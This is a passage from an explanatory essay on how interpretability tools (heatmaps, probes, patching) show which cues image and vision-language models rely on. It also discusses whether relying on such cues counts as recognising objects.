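Two of the jigsaw patterns clearly drove the network's answer, but it is less clear that they were the wrong cue, since a person who saw a photograph covered in interlocking pieces might also say "jigsaw puzzle". Anders and colleagues call this a bias in the data. They may be right, but the 95 points show only that the pattern affects the network's answer.

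Once researchers know about a cue, they can try to remove the network's reliance on it. Anders and colleagues added the truck watermark to every training picture of garbage trucks and four other categories, so that it no longer indicated a truck. A network that trained further on these pictures scored 99.8% on the normal test, against 98.2% for one that trained on the originals. With the watermark on every test picture, the scores were 99.8% and 96.4%. There were only 250 test pictures, so the difference on the normal test is about four pictures.

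Two kinds of heatmap can also differ for the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared relevance propagation with *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score, on networks trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball and the tunnel that a trained network was digging through the wall. Sensitivity analysis highlighted the area around the ball but not the tunnel. The two methods measure different things, so neither has to be wrong, but someone who saw only one heatmap would get a different idea of what the network relied on than someone who saw only the other.

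### Models that learn without labels

Many image models now learn without labels, for example by matching two crops of one photograph, or a photograph with its caption. Engineers then build classifiers on these models, so a hidden cue in one model can affect many programs. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures here are from the preprint.

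Researchers at BIFOLD used a form of relevance propagation to trace why a model treats two pictures as similar. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, treated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they had text printed on them. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the institute, explains that PubMedCLIP inherited this behaviour from CLIP.

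A classifier built on PubMedCLIP wrongly reported COVID-19 in 14% of the test patients who did not have it. All of these mistakes were on X-rays from a collection that also supplied the COVID-19 cases. The classifier got 10 of the 25 patients without COVID-19 in that collection wrong, a rate of 40%, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few patients. It made no mistakes on the other 45 healthy patients, whose X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health, and including them made the overall error rate much lower.

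In ordinary photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck. In photographs of fish, all three seemed to respond to the people holding the fish or swimming near them. The researchers then tested classifiers on pictures in which the logo or the presence of people no longer helped to predict the label.

| | Original pictures | Cue no longer helpful |
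|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, fish | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR, fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels, fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

These drops are real but modest. Kauffmann and colleagues say that the models trained without labels were "unresponsive to fish features", which is hard to reconcile with the scores. A classifier built on Barlow Twins still sorted 16 kinds of fish with 75.6% accuracy when every picture had a person in it, so it must have used something other than the person to tell the fish apart. The heatmaps showed what made two pictures similar overall, but the classifier could evidently use information that contributed little to that similarity.

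It is also debatable whether a person is the wrong cue for a model with no particular task. As Kauffmann and colleagues point out, detecting people is useful for many purposes. It becomes a problem only when someone builds a fish classifier on the model.

Their other case was a simple factory inspection program, which scored each product by how much its photograph differed from photographs of good products and flagged it as faulty if the score was too high. It missed only 4% of defects, and its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defect itself, which would reassure most people. But when the researchers broke the score down by fineness of detail as well as by position, some of it came from fine-grained noise in the background. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out the noise, the program missed 26% of defects. An ordinary heatmap shows where the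 relevant pixels are, but not what the program is responding to there.

The study presents itself as the first to show such effects in learning without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every fault-detection model it examined.

### Present, decodable and used

A heatmap divides up the score for an answer. Researchers can also ask what information a model contains, whatever answer it gives. To do this they train a *probe*, a small separate classifier that tries to read some fact from the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues did this when they showed that LLaVA-OneVision's encoder distinguished five-legged animals from four-legged ones. It is easy to confuse three different claims about such a fact:

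- The information is *present* if the internal numbers vary with the fact. This is a very weak claim. The pixels of a photograph already contain the information that the animal is a cow, so even the grass rule receives it.
- The information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from those numbers.
- The information is *used* if changing it inside the model would change the answer.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, using three internal units that hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the unit with the full total and multiplies the others by zero. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. If we replaced the 5 with 500, the output would still be 9. Yet a probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly, which could mislead someone into concluding that the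 network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

A probe can itself learn a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the fact it is meant to detect, and that a powerful enough probe can fit noise. If we used the original benchmark to train a probe to find cows from the grass rule's internal grass signal, it would be right 95% of the time, and we might wrongly conclude that the grass rule represents cows. Training the probe on shuffled backgrounds would prevent this mistake.

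Even a better probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe decodes, because a picture can affect both an internal state and the answer without the state affecting the answer. Testing whether the state matters requires changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early method, *amnesic probing*, which removes the information that a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. Experiments with this method showed that how well a probe can decode a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on that property.

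Another method, *patching*, copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used it on networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network's state that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the corresponding parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probes can therefore both understate and overstate what a network uses.

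How researchers build a probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes read a quantity well, but changing the network's internal numbers along the directions those probes identified had the wrong effect or too little effect. When the researchers used the results of such interventions to adjust and select probes, the probes were largely faithful.

Many mistakes by vision-language models seem to involve information that the models contain but fail to use. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this explains 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that probes could read the evidence for the right answer in the intermediate layers of three models, but that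 this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. The researchers confirmed this by swapping internal states between runs.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the picture barely affected one model's answer. In six models, probes on the part that processes the picture distinguished altered pictures from unaltered ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies offer, because detecting a change in a picture doesn't require recognising what is in it.

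Interventions can be hard to interpret too. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which parts of a vision-language model's internal representation of an image drive its answers, and found that they often lay outside the object in question. The model may have relied on the background, but these networks also mix information from different parts of an image as they process it, so a state at the position of some grass may contain information about a cow elsewhere in the image.

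### Detecting answers that ignore the picture

Asadi and colleagues showed that models can answer many questions about pictures they never received. *Mirage Probes*, a study from June 2026, tested whether a model's internal states can be used to detect when it answers without relying on a picture it did receive. The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, on three benchmarks.

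Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the picture, so to find examples where it didn't, the researchers ran each question with and without the picture. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer "mirage-like". If, when the picture was missing, the model said it could not answer, they labelled its answer with the picture "non-mirage-like". They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs with the same picture and meaning but different labels. Such pairs make it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the topic.

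The table gives accuracy on the three benchmarks combined. The ordinary probe uses the model's main internal state when the model has the picture. The difference probe uses the change in that state between the runs with and without the picture. The text baseline uses only the words of the model's response.

| | Ordinary probe | Difference probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, matched pairs | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
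| Qwen, matched pairs | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |
| Ovis, all examples | 71.4% | 92.1% | 75.7% |
| Qwen, all examples | 59.0% | 84.4% | 72.8% |

The ordinary probes beat the text baseline by 7 to 9 points on the matched pairs, so they probably detected something beyond the wording. They did worse than the baseline on the full set of examples, which makes those results much less informative.

The difference probe's impressive scores are partly a result of how the labels were made. The labels came from comparing the responses with and without the picture, and this probe compares the internal states from the same two runs. If the responses were nearly identical, the states would probably be similar too. The probe may be good at detecting that a picture made little difference, but that is less surprising than detecting a hidden failure to use the picture.

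The labels are also only a rough guide to whether a model used the picture, because a model that could answer from the text alone may still use the picture when it has one.

The researchers suggest there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and another in which it constructs a false picture internally. Their main evidence is that probes worked better on the radiology benchmark, where the questions contain few clues to the answer. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and acknowledge they did no causal test, so the study shows that something about mirages can be decoded, but not that the models use it.

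### The grass rule has nothing left to reveal

We made up the grass rule, so we already know that a grass detector inside the model determines the label. People who know this still disagree about whether the model recognises cows, so more internal evidence could not settle their disagreement. For a real model, internal evidence can show which cue drives an answer, if someone confirms it by intervening on the model. Whether using that cue counts as recognition is a separate question, though which cue the model uses matters more to some positions than to others.

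Looking inside a model can help people who think that relying on the wrong cue rules out recognition, because it gives them a way to find the cue. Without the heatmaps, the tag on the horse pictures might have gone unnoticed for several more years. But people who hold this view still have to explain why a cue is wrong, and the jigsaw patterns show that this isn't always obvious, even when the cue's effect is.

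If recognising objects requires only a reliable cue, a hidden cue matters because it may stop being reliable. On this view, it would be acceptable for the factory program to rely on noise as long as the noise continued to help. The engineers would still benefit from knowing that it relies on noise, because they could then predict that better photographs would make the program worse.

Internal evidence could be most useful for testing whether a program that uses the mixed rule has a better ability that the background is hiding. An engineer could block the background's influence inside the program and retest it on the swapped set, where it scored 60%. If the score rose to 95%, the program could evidently tell the animals apart. If it stayed near 60%, there would be little hidden ability to credit. But Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new one, and they might say the same of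 a program with part of it switched off.

If recognising a cow requires representing it, looking inside the model could rule out a giant lookup table like Block's. It could also show whether some internal state tracks the cow when the background changes from grass to sand, and whether that state affects the label. But if what a state means depends partly on its history, looking inside is not enough, because no internal measurement could distinguish two identical grass detectors that companies had trained for different purposes.
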